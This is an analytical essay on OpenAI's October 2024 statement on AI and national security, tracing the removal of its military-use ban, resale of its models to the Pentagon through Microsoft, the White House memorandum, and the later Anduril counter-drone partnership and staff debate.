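# OpenAI's October 2024 statement on AI and national security

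## What did OpenAI allow armed forces to do before October 2024?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a short statement called "OpenAI's approach to AI and national security" on 24 October 2024. The company argued for working with the United States and its allies on national security, and explained how it would judge such work. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Its usage policies set out what customers may not do with its models, and customers who break them can lose their accounts. Until January 2024, those policies barred armed forces from using the models, at least on paper.

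### The ban and its replacement

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces the list in an appendix. Sarah Shoker, OpenAI's former geopolitics lead, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company already had "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021.

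OpenAI then rewrote the whole page and removed the military entry. The Intercept reported the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, which compared the two versions.

| | Until 10 January 2024 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | Do not "develop or use weapons" |
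| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | No entry |

The deletion was easy to miss. The changelog on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) page describes that day's revision as making the rules clearer and adding guidance for particular services, and does not mention armies. Even Bai (2024), a volunteer who set out to log such changes, overlooked it, writing in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that the new universal rules "integrated the preexisting restrictions".

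The new text no longer barred a type of customer and a field of activity. It still barred certain effects, namely hurting people, destroying property and developing weapons, and it slightly widened the weapons ban to cover use as well as development.

If a supply officer had asked ChatGPT to draft an order for field rations, the old rule would almost certainly have forbidden it. The policy listed military activity as an example of activity with a "high risk of physical harm", which left little room to argue that a particular military task was harmless. The new rule allowed the request, because rations injure nobody and it no longer mattered that the officer was in the military. An order for artillery shells is harder to judge. The officer would be neither developing a weapon nor using one, and the 2024 wording doesn't make clear whether filling in the form counts as harming others. (OpenAI's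 current rules do name weapons procurement.) The Intercept found custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform which suggested that US military staff were already using the technology to speed up paperwork.

### OpenAI's reasons, and three objections

OpenAI defended the change as making its rules clearer and giving it room to work with governments. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that ordinary users could remember, now that anyone could build a customised version of ChatGPT. Felix called the principle "Don't harm others" "broad yet easily grasped". Felix also wrote that some "national security use cases" fitted OpenAI's mission, and cited cybersecurity tools it was making with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

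Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, expanded on this at Davos on 16 January. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the old policy was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", so many people thought it ruled out work they considered plainly good. Her examples were the DARPA project and early talks about preventing suicide among veterans. In the same interview, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), she said that democracies "need to be in the lead on this technology" and that Washington had not asked OpenAI to limit its work with foreign militaries, though the company was concentrating on American agencies.

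The DARPA example is weaker support for removing the ban than it appears, because the ban had not stopped OpenAI from joining the project. On 9 August 2023, five months before the rewrite, DARPA (2023) announced its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all agreed to lend the competitors technology and expertise. Makanju's account is consistent with this, because she said only that people *thought* the ban covered such projects. That is a decent reason to clarify the rule, but OpenAI could have done so by adding an explicit exception for defensive cyber work instead of removing the whole entry.

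Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She had warned of the risks of military use in a 2022 paper co-written with OpenAI researchers. The old policy had disallowed military work, while the new one replaced that ban with an emphasis on "flexibility and compliance with the law", and much warfare is lawful. Khlaaf argued that language models are biased and make things up, so armies that relied on them would conduct less precise operations and kill more civilians.

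Felix answered that any use of OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property remained off limits, "including by the military". Taken literally, this is stricter than Khlaaf recognized, because it bars injuring people even where the law permits it. That would rule out using the technology for much of an army's work. But when The Intercept asked whether the harm rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say, so it is unclear how literally to take the rule.

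Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to the timing, given reports that AI systems were being used to target civilians in Gaza. She also asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language. OpenAI gave no specific answer, and it hadn't given one under the earlier, clearer rule either. In the spring of 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, talked publicly about using "ChatGPT sort of stuff" to predict things that human analysts miss. When The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would apply its ban in that case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023). The worry about enforcement is fair, but it applies to the old rule about as much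 as to the new one.

The third critic was Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s. She noticed that moving from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left space for OpenAI to support military operations "as long as the application doesn't directly involve weapons development narrowly defined". In her view a weapon is one part of a larger system that includes the command networks directing it, and a company that supplies the rest of the system can't honestly claim to have nothing to do with the weapon. I̶t̶

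 took only three months for a concrete case to turn up, and it came from OpenAI's largest investor.

### Buying the same models from Microsoft

Microsoft had invested a reported $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its models through its own cloud service, Azure. In June 2023, while OpenAI's ban on military use was still in force, Microsoft opened those models to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for federal, state and local agencies. These customers included the Defense Department. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official had confirmed that the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon body that collects and shares military research, would experiment with the models.

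*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (The Intercept, 2024) reports that Microsoft said its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract. By that account, OpenAI's ban applied only to customers who bought from OpenAI, and the military could get the same model through Microsoft.

On 17 October 2023 Nehemiah Kuhns, a Microsoft specialist, gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on a contractor's public website and reported on them in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*. Kuhns suggested using OpenAI's models to analyse images and video for surveillance. He also suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to produce pictures for training battle management systems, the software that gives commanders an overview of the fighting and helps them coordinate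 troops, artillery and air strikes. Presumably the generated pictures would have taught the software to recognise real airstrips or tanks.

Suchman had described something very close to this. She told The Intercept that any line between making training data and fighting would be "spurious", because the supplier is still helping to prepare for war. Khlaaf doubted the idea would work, saying DALL-E's pictures were too inaccurate to stand in for a real battlefield. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeous replied that the company had no part in the pitch, had sold no tools to the Defense Department, and prohibited the use of its tools to develop weapons or injure people. She did not say whether that prohibition would cover a battle management system. Microsoft said the idea was only a potential use and that it had not begun the work.

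Kuhns had said on a podcast that Microsoft let federal customers opt out of certain guardrails on OpenAI's models. OpenAI told Poulson that it offered no opt-outs from its usage policies, and that he should ask Microsoft about Microsoft's. Both statements can be true. Microsoft let approved customers modify the content filters, which block certain requests and answers, and turn off logging of what they typed. Neither step changes what a customer is allowed to do, but a rule is hard to enforce when the filter is off and the seller keeps no record of the conversation.

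None of this proves that the American military used OpenAI's models heavily during the ban, as the confirmed case is a research library running experiments. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By March 2024 OpenAI had dropped the ban, and the figure combines the two companies' products, so OpenAI's share of the growth is unclear. Still, the finding suggests that OpenAI's direct sales were a poor guide to which armies used its models.

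### Towards direct sales

During 2024 OpenAI began to seek its own national security business. On 13 June it appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) presented this as a security appointment, saying Nakasone would sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee and help protect the company's models and computers from attack. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, wrote in response, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," as Roytburg (2024) reported in Fortune. But OpenAI clearly needed someone who understood state hackers, and the appointment alone is weak evidence that it planned to sell to the military.

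OpenAI's hiring of Katrina Mulligan is better evidence, because her job was national security work. She had been chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army and, before that, a senior Pentagon official for special operations, according to her Aspen Security Forum biography.

Meanwhile, armed forces' indirect access to OpenAI's models grew. In August, Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, said they would combine their services for US military and intelligence customers, with Microsoft supplying GPT-4 and other OpenAI models (Meyer, 2024, *Microsoft's new alliance and Anduril's sky-high $14 billion valuation*). The package was meant for classified networks.

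By October OpenAI had its own sales channel. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, cited a Forbes report that OpenAI hoped to win Defense Department work through a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly and with little paperwork. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI, Carahsoft Partner for AI in Defense Industry Contracts* adds that the deal gave OpenAI access to CHESS, a Pentagon programme for buying computer hardware and software. The same week, OpenAI hired Palantir's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, for the same role.

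The Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None named OpenAI, though Lazzaro pointed out that OpenAI's models could be reaching the department through other firms' contracts. In her article of 17 October 2024, a week before the statement, she wrote that OpenAI was "seeking out military uses it forbade this time last year".

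## What does the statement say, and what does it leave undecided?

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum in which he directed American security agencies on how to use AI. OpenAI published its statement in response the same day, as a post of about 700 words. Much of the post makes sense only when read alongside the memorandum.

### What the White House ordered

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to have its agencies use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to keep working with allies on international rules for the technology. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this the country's "first-ever strategy for harnessing the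 power and managing the risks of AI" in national security (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

Biden worried that the government would move too slowly on AI, as well as about misuse. He wrote that private companies held much of the computing power and expertise behind modern AI, and that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it failed to work with them. So he gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Its tasks included simplifying bidding for companies without experienced contracting teams, which was good news for a newcomer like OpenAI. He also told officials to speed up permits for AI data centres and the power lines that feed them.

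The safeguards are mostly in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibits nine uses of AI. For instance, agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions are conditional. An agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only if trained staff oversee the estimates and the agency has rigorously tested the system.

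Other uses count as "high-impact" if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks, such as risks to safety or civil liberties. Labelling somebody a suspected terrorist is one example. An agency may go ahead with such a use after it weighs the benefits against the risks, tries the system in realistic conditions, trains its operators and makes particular people accountable. Its chief AI officer can waive any of these steps for a year at a time, on grounds that include an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The White House left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive.

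OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum as "an important step forward" and repeated several of its themes, especially democratic values and American leadership. It agreed with Biden that the country needed more chips, power generation and data centres. OpenAI needed all of these for its own business, so its agreement is weak evidence for the claim. OpenAI mentioned "essential guardrails" without listing any of the nine prohibitions. It also did not mention Biden's request that a government institute test at least two leading AI models before their release.

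### The argument for working with governments

OpenAI's case has four steps, spread over a few paragraphs:

1. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that people share widely in the benefits of AI.
2. That requires AI shaped by democratic values.
3. So democracies should lead in developing AI.
4. So supporting the security work of the United States and its allies serves the mission.

The first step describes OpenAI's own purpose, so there isn't much to dispute, though the wording is softer than usual. OpenAI usually promises to benefit "all of humanity", as it does again in OpenAI (2026), but in the statement it described building AI to benefit "the most people possible". The difference could matter in this field because security work is usually directed against people who are also part of humanity. OpenAI could reply that people on both sides benefit when a war is prevented.

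OpenAI calls a democratic vision "essential" to spreading AI's benefits but doesn't support the claim. "Essential" implies that the benefits can't spread widely any other way, yet a cheap, accurate medical chatbot would help patients in a dictatorship too. It is easy to believe the weaker claim that people who can vote a government out have a better chance of getting their share of whatever AI produces. OpenAI also uses "democratic" in two senses. Sometimes it means a political system with free elections and rights, but in the phrase "democratize access" it means that lots of people can use the product, and a reason to want one isn't necessarily a reason to want the other.

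For the third step, OpenAI gives one reason, that AI can strengthen or undermine democratic values. This supports the conclusion only if democracies can be relied on to use AI well. Biden argued more fully that losing the American lead would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", and that keeping it would let like-minded countries limit misuse and slow the spread of digital authoritarianism. That is a serious argument, and anyone who cares about human rights should probably care which governments lead. But leadership by democracies helps only as far as they restrain themselves. The White House forbade its own agencies to profile people for exercising their rights, presumably because a democratic government could be tempted to do so.

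The fourth step is the weakest because it moves from who develops AI to who uses it and for what. A country can lead in developing AI while its army uses very little of it. For example, OpenAI built GPT-4 while its policies banned military use. To connect development to use, OpenAI says that AI, with proper safeguards, can "help protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". That may be true, but OpenAI gives no example of a language model deterring anyone. It also doesn't consider that an adversary might respond to American adoption by speeding up its own.

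Two other arguments would have supported the fourth step better than the one OpenAI gave, and either would have connected security work to the mission more directly. The first is that a democracy that can't defend itself won't lead for long. The second is that if the more careful AI companies refuse to sell to armies, the armies will buy from the less careful ones.

Even if every step of OpenAI's argument holds, it supports only helping governments advance AI "in a way that upholds democratic values". It can't justify a particular contract until somebody has checked that the contract meets this condition, so a lot depends on how OpenAI checks.

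### Two filters

A proposed project has to comply with OpenAI's usage policies and then pass an internal review. OpenAI summarised the policies as prohibiting anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons".

The summary omits the word "use" from the rule OpenAI adopted in January 2024, which said "develop or use weapons". This looks like shorthand. OpenAI's changelog records no revision of the policies between January 2024 and January 2025, so the longer wording still applied. A spokesperson had also used the short form in January 2024, in a reply to the technology site Engadget that EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes. The omission matters little anyway, since most ways of using a weapon harm people or destroy property.

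OpenAI said that over the past several months it had developed a framework for assessing national security partnerships. Its Product Policy and National Security teams led a formal process for checking each potential use against its policies and four values.

| Value | How OpenAI defined it in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Democratic values | People should develop and use AI in ways that "promote freedom, protect individual rights, and foster innovation". This takes "tangible steps" to widen access and to get the most economic, educational and social benefit from the technology. |
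| Safety | The goal is "to protect people from harm". AI should reduce risks, improve security and safeguard human rights. |
| Responsibility | AI should serve "the common good". OpenAI's policies forbid using it to "cause harm or infringe on basic rights", and the company applies this rigorously to all potential partners. |
| Accountability | Every application of AI needs oversight, ethical standards and clear rules on its use. OpenAI singled out government and security work as needing them most. |

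These values are hard to disagree with, which limits their use for screening projects. A reviewer needs to know what to do when protecting one group means hurting another, but OpenAI didn't rank the values or say how seriously a project must violate one to be rejected. The entry on responsibility mostly refers back to the usage policies, which the project has already passed. The entry on accountability adds a requirement for oversight, but OpenAI didn't say who would provide it.

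Some of the people reviewing a deal may have had an interest in making it. Katrina Mulligan, the former Pentagon official, was OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, and the National Security team that helped lead the review may also have been looking for partners. OpenAI didn't describe how the teams divided the work, so this concern may be unfair, and the Product Policy team may have been able to block a project by itself. But OpenAI made no promise similar to the White House's instruction that agencies have high-impact systems evaluated, where practicable, by a reviewer who had no direct part in developing them.

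### The work OpenAI named

OpenAI gave three examples of work already under way. One was its cyber defence work with DARPA.

Another was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran American foreign aid and used ChatGPT to cut paperwork. According to the federal technology news site FedScoop, OpenAI had also hoped the tool would make it easier for new and local organisations to work with the agency.

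The last was a partnership with the national laboratory at Los Alamos. OpenAI (2024) announced in July that the two would study how laboratory scientists could safely use AI models that handle more than text. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) put more weight on the dangers, describing a study of AI's biological capabilities and risks. Erick LeBrun, a scientist there, said that the possible misuse of advanced AI for biological threats remained "largely unexplored".

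All three projects are easy cases. Helping an aid agency with paperwork is national security work only in a loose sense, and the other two projects are meant to prevent attacks and accidents. Someone who opposed all work on weapons could support all three, so we can infer little from them about how OpenAI would treat a harder request.

The suggestions for future work come closer to the battlefield. OpenAI said it could help with scientific research, logistics, translation and summarisation, and with efforts to "study and mitigate civilian harm". Military logistics includes moving ammunition as well as food. OpenAI didn't specify what the work on civilian harm would involve. It could mean using a model to read reports of past strikes and find out why bystanders died, or to estimate how many bystanders the next strike would kill. The second is one of the uses the White House prohibited without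 rigorous testing and trained oversight.

A week before the statement, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that models could directly support deadly operations without functioning as weapons. Translation is a good test of this claim because it is a use OpenAI itself proposed.

### A hard case: translating an intercepted call

Suppose an American intelligence unit records phone calls in a war zone and asks an OpenAI model to translate and summarise them. In one call, a man mentions the house where a militia leader will sleep on Thursday. The unit passes on the summary, an officer compares it with drone footage, and on Thursday a missile kills the leader and two neighbours.

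Whether the unit used the model to harm people depends on how broadly one reads the usage policies. On a narrow reading it didn't, because the analyst asked for a translation, and a human linguist could have supplied the same one. On a broader reading it did, because the translation contributed to three deaths, and anyone could have foreseen something like this, since armies listen to calls partly to find targets. OpenAI had declined in January to say how broadly "harm" applied to military work, and it didn't settle the matter in October. The ban on developing weapons doesn't settle it either, since nobody developed one. Whether the analyst helped to use a weapon depends on whether a weapon includes the information used to aim it.

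OpenAI's policies contained another relevant rule, which the statement omitted. In the January reply that EEDesignIt quotes, the spokesperson said that customers could not use OpenAI's tools "for communications surveillance". Translating intercepted calls is very close to that. OpenAI later enforced its surveillance rules against people who were less directly involved in spying. TechSpot reports that OpenAI banned a set of accounts whose users wanted to send Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West. The monitoring tool ran on other companies' models, and the users had asked ChatGPT only for sales pitches and help with debugging.

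If debugging the tool breaks the rule, then translating the calls should too, unless the rule has an exception for lawful intelligence work by approved governments. OpenAI may well have intended one, since it would be odd to offer translation to security agencies and expect them never to use it on intercepted material. But the statement contains no such exception.

If the policies allow the project, the reviewers turn to the values. Safety could count for or against it, because the militia leader may have been planning to kill hundreds of people, while the neighbours were planning nothing. Democratic values include protecting individual rights, but OpenAI didn't say whether the reviewer should consider the rights of Americans, of the man on the phone or of everyone. Accountability is probably the most useful value here. A reviewer could insist that a human linguist check each translation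 before anybody acted on it, which would catch some of the errors language models make. But the definition doesn't require this, and the unit's ordinary chain of command might count as oversight.

The decision is harder because reviewers assess a "use case", presumably before the work starts, when nobody knows about the house or Thursday. They would be approving translation for this unit in general. The outcome depends on whether they ask what the unit does with its translations, and OpenAI didn't say how far ahead they look. An honest reviewer could decide either way, but approval seems more likely because translation was on OpenAI's own list of suggestions.

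The White House framework doesn't mention translation either, but an official could use it to work out which facts matter in the same case, which OpenAI's published text doesn't allow. If the summary was a principal basis for the strike, the use was high-impact, and the unit should have tested the model and trained the analyst first. If the unit used the model to label the man a suspected terrorist, the use is presumed to be high-impact. If the unit circulated an analysis that rested solely on the model's output, it had to warn its readers. The officer could get around these rules by saying that the drone footage was the real basis for the decision, or the agency could issue a waiver.

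### What OpenAI left out

The words "surveillance", "targeting" and "autonomous" don't appear in the statement, so it doesn't give OpenAI's position on the most disputed military uses of AI. Because the usage policies still applied, the omission doesn't mean that OpenAI had decided to allow these uses.

OpenAI also gave no test for which countries qualify, named none besides the United States, and didn't say who would choose the others. It referred to "allied" efforts and to countries that share values such as freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. Those groups overlap but aren't the same, because some American allies jail journalists and some democracies aren't American allies. Biden was also vague, writing of "select allies and partners", but he gave the Pentagon 150 days to assess developing and sharing AI with them, including a potential list of countries.

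OpenAI described no role in the review for anyone outside the company. It hoped to help set norms "with transparency and care", but it didn't promise to publish its decisions, or even to count the projects it turned down. The White House asked for a bit more from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had to publish the number of waivers they granted each year even though they do much of their work in secret.

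OpenAI wrote that its usage policies bound "anyone", but it described the internal review as a way to assess its own partnerships and did not mention militaries that get its models through another company. US Africa Command, the headquarters for American military operations on the continent, had just done so. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024), published the day after the statement, describes a procurement document dated 30 September in which the command sought to buy Microsoft's cloud services without considering other sellers and listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it found essential. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the purchase, which was worth less than $15 million.

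An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. If so, the command's plans presumably never came before OpenAI's reviewers, and a customer could apparently avoid the review altogether by buying OpenAI's technology from another company. Africa Command said it needed help drawing "actionable insights from vast amounts of data", which is too little detail to tell whether the review would have stopped its plans.

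The statement's lack of detail about particular uses is understandable. It is a short post of principles, and the detailed limits on a project belong in the agreement with the customer, where some may be secret for good reasons. OpenAI was also new to this work, and might have got exact rules for translation or logistics wrong if it had written them before seeing many real requests. The reviewers may have had more precise criteria that the company didn't publish. OpenAI did publicly commit to reviewing every national security project, which gave employees and journalists something to hold it to. But these points don't explain as well why OpenAI didn't say who could overrule the two teams, or whether a sale through Microsoft counted. It could have covered each in a sentence without giving away any secrets.

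## How did the press, outside experts and OpenAI's staff respond?

Almost nobody outside OpenAI commented on the statement when it came out. The bigger reaction came six weeks later, when OpenAI agreed to work with a weapons maker and some of its employees objected.

### Coverage of the text

The Hill, MediaPost and The Intercept reported on the statement in its first days, but none quoted a named expert on it. Experts focused on the White House memorandum. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave their views on the memorandum in the center's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Just Security, an online forum on national security law, ran a similar round-up. Their focus makes sense, since Biden was giving orders to the Pentagon and the spy agencies, while OpenAI was only describing how it meant to choose its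 own projects.

The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* led with American leadership in AI, and most of the article repeats OpenAI's own words. The criticism comes in the last sentence, which says that changes in OpenAI's leadership and its plan to become a for-profit business had "some experts questioning" whether it would keep to its values. The Hill didn't name the experts or give their reasoning, but it is easy to guess. Nobody outside OpenAI enforced the four values, so they depended on the company's willingness to turn down money. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bownds (2024) reposted in *The Future of Warfare*, and such losses make it harder to refuse a contract. Still, OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use before it restructured, so the restructuring can't be the whole explanation for its interest in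 the Pentagon.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves To Support Federal Agencies, Prevention Of Cyberattacks*, written for the advertising trade, described a "contradiction" in the timing. OpenAI pledged a role in national security just as Miles Brundage, who led its work on readiness for artificial general intelligence, was leaving and the company was moving his colleagues to other teams. MediaPost offered no evidence that the pledge and the staff changes were connected. Brundage said he was leaving to start or join a nonprofit that would research AI policy.

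### The Africa Command purchase

Of the three, only The Intercept compared the values with an actual customer. Its 25 October article was mainly about US Africa Command's purchase of OpenAI tools through Microsoft. This was the first confirmed purchase by a combatant command, a military headquarters that directs operations in a region or field.

The command wanted to analyse data and run programs that process human language. It wrote that without Microsoft's AI tools, it could face delayed decisions and "compromised situational awareness".

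The Intercept argued that the command's record "would seem incompatible" with OpenAI's framework. At least 15 officers who had benefited from American security assistance had taken part in 12 coups in West Africa and the greater Sahel. Colonel Mamady Doumbouya, whom the command had trained, overthrew the government of Guinea in 2021, and the command's chief later told a congressional committee that the two shared "core values". The command announced that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but a secret military investigation found that it had killed at least three civilians, including a woman and her four-year-old daughter.

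OpenAI had promised to evaluate each "use case", and the coups are evidence about the customer rather than any particular use. A command with a terrible record could use a language model to plan a training exercise without harming anyone. But OpenAI had also said that it applied its ban on infringing basic rights to all potential partnerships, and it is hard to assess a partner without looking at its past conduct.

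The Somalia strike seems more relevant than the coups, because analysts got it wrong despite months of "target development", and the command wanted AI to analyse data. Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the command's plans "extremely alarming" because it expected greater accuracy from tools that "consistently fabricate outputs". A defender of the purchase could answer that a model might also catch errors that tired analysts miss, and OpenAI had offered in its statement to help reduce civilian harm. It is impossible to say which effect would be larger without knowing the task or how carefully the command would test the model.

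OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command, but that didn't address any of this. It could reasonably have pointed out that it hadn't broken a promise, because the command wrote its request more than three weeks before OpenAI published the values.

### The Anduril partnership

OpenAI couldn't give the same reply about its next deal, a partnership with Anduril Industries announced on 4 December 2024. Anduril is an American company that sells weapons, and software that lets them act autonomously, to militaries around the world. The Wall Street Journal reported that this was OpenAI's first deal with a commercial weapons maker.

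The partnership concerned Anduril's defences against drones. The system detects a drone, tracks it and assesses whether it is a threat. If it is, the military can jam its electronics, send another drone after it or bring it down in some other way. TurDef's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* lists the hardware, including Pulsar jammers, a four-rotor "kamikaze" drone called Anvil, and Roadrunner-M, a loitering munition (a weapon that can circle in the air before it strikes).

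Anduril and OpenAI said in a joint press release that they would explore using OpenAI's models to combine urgent data quickly, reduce the work of human operators and give them a clearer view of what was happening (ASDNews carries the full release in *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, 2024). The companies said they would train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations. In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, an Anduril spokesperson said the tools would help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately".

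If a radar picked up several small objects flying towards a base at night, a model trained on earlier attacks might tell the operator which were probably armed drones and which would arrive first. The operator would then choose what to do. This is a guess, as the companies didn't say whether the model would also recommend a response, but they did say they wanted to improve the system's ability to "detect, assess and respond", which could include recommending one.

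There was a real need for defences against drones. NextGen Defense noted in its report on the deal that a drone attack on an American base in Jordan had killed three soldiers in January 2024. Anduril also had a financial interest in this work, having announced a $200 million contract in November to supply its counter-drone system to the Marine Corps. Defense One suggested that the partnership might be connected to another Anduril contract, worth $100 million, for organising battlefield data. The companies didn't disclose what either would earn from the partnership.

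Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the partnership in much the same terms as the October statement, saying the company supported American-led efforts to make sure AI "upholds democratic values". The companies also made an argument that OpenAI had left out in October, warning that the United States was in a race with China and could fall behind adversaries who would use AI to threaten other countries.

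### Is a defensive weapon a weapon?

OpenAI's rules against using weapons and destroying property still applied. A spokesperson said the partnership with Anduril complied because it focused on defending against unmanned aircraft, NextGen Defense reported. The companies added that Anduril would not use OpenAI's technology with its other weapons. Khlaaf objected that a defensive weapon is still a weapon.

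Khlaaf is right about the wording of the policies. OpenAI had made no exception for defensive weapons, and a munition that destroys drones is clearly a weapon. A drone is also somebody's property. Lucy Suchman had already rejected separating a weapon from the system around it, as OpenAI would be doing if it said that its models only interpret data and that Anduril builds the munition. The connection is closer here than in most of the cases that worried her, because the model's assessment is meant to help somebody decide whether to shoot.

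OpenAI has a much better case if we consider the rule's purpose. The rule presumably exists to stop people getting hurt, and destroying an armed drone on its way to a barracks hurts nobody and may save dozens of lives, so a rule that forbade it would be a bad one. The statement's value of safety also supports allowing it.

But then OpenAI was relying on an unwritten exception, and nobody outside the company could tell how much it allowed. The same counter-drone system can protect a hospital or an invading column of tanks. In the second case, the drones it destroys may be the defenders' best chance of stopping the invasion. The system can be called defensive because it stops drones, even when it is supporting an attack.

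The restriction to unmanned aircraft is more useful, because it means that nobody is on board when the target crashes. But the companies blurred it in their press release, where they wrote that American and allied forces faced threats from "both emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms", meaning older crewed aircraft. The partnership's stated focus was still drones, so this may just be loose drafting. But if Anduril used the models to help shoot down a crewed helicopter, OpenAI could no longer say that the technology harmed no one.

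### The argument inside OpenAI

Some employees spotted the same problem on the day of the announcement. The Washington Post reviewed messages from OpenAI's internal discussion forums, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024) summarises its report. Employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to drone defence, and asked how it would prevent its use against manned aircraft or for other military purposes. They also wanted more transparency. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Others supported the deal. The Decoder doesn't say how many employees took each side, so it is unclear from its summary what most of the staff thought.

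Executives quickly answered that the work with Anduril was solely defensive, that democratically elected governments needed access to the most advanced technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI whatever OpenAI did. Altman said the company was proud to help protect "the people who risk their lives to keep our families and our country safe".

This argument was better than the statement's because it connected democratic leadership in AI to security work: if hostile governments will arm themselves with AI anyway, democracies that abstain will be less able to defend themselves.

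Some employees replied that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies. The objection is a good one, because OpenAI had never said which allies it was willing to help, and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, talked in the press release about filling gaps in air defence "across the world". It is probably less serious for this product than for others, because the ability to shoot down drones makes a dictator less dangerous to his own citizens than the ability to read their messages would.

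The executives were less convincing on how they would enforce the limit. In The Decoder's account, they restated the purpose of the deal but described no technical barrier or contract term that would stop Anduril from using the models more widely. The companies promised "robust oversight" in their press release but didn't say who would provide it. They also didn't mention the review by the Product Policy and National Security teams that OpenAI had described six weeks earlier. Those teams may well have reviewed the project, but employees couldn't learn from the announcement how the teams had reached their decision.

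Altman stood by the Anduril deal. Defense One pointed out that Google, by contrast, had once walked away from a lucrative Pentagon contract after employees and users objected. The Decoder and GZERO Media also covered the dispute, but neither mentions anyone leaving OpenAI over the Anduril deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over a later Pentagon deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

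### Support from defence experts

Outside the company, the clearest support came from Emelia Probasco, a former Pentagon official and a senior fellow at CSET. She discussed the Anduril deal in a Washington Post op-ed on 23 December. CSET's notice of the op-ed has the same title, *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

Her case was more practical than OpenAI's. She told GZERO Media, in *The AI military-industrial complex is here*, that the armed forces needed Silicon Valley's expertise to stay at the cutting edge. But she said that security officials were "not quite sure what they're going to do with" generative AI, and that some of its best uses might be dull tasks such as writing press releases and filling in personnel forms. She worried that the two sides would become too cozy, and that people would again expect technology companies to solve everything,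 as they had in the early days of social media.

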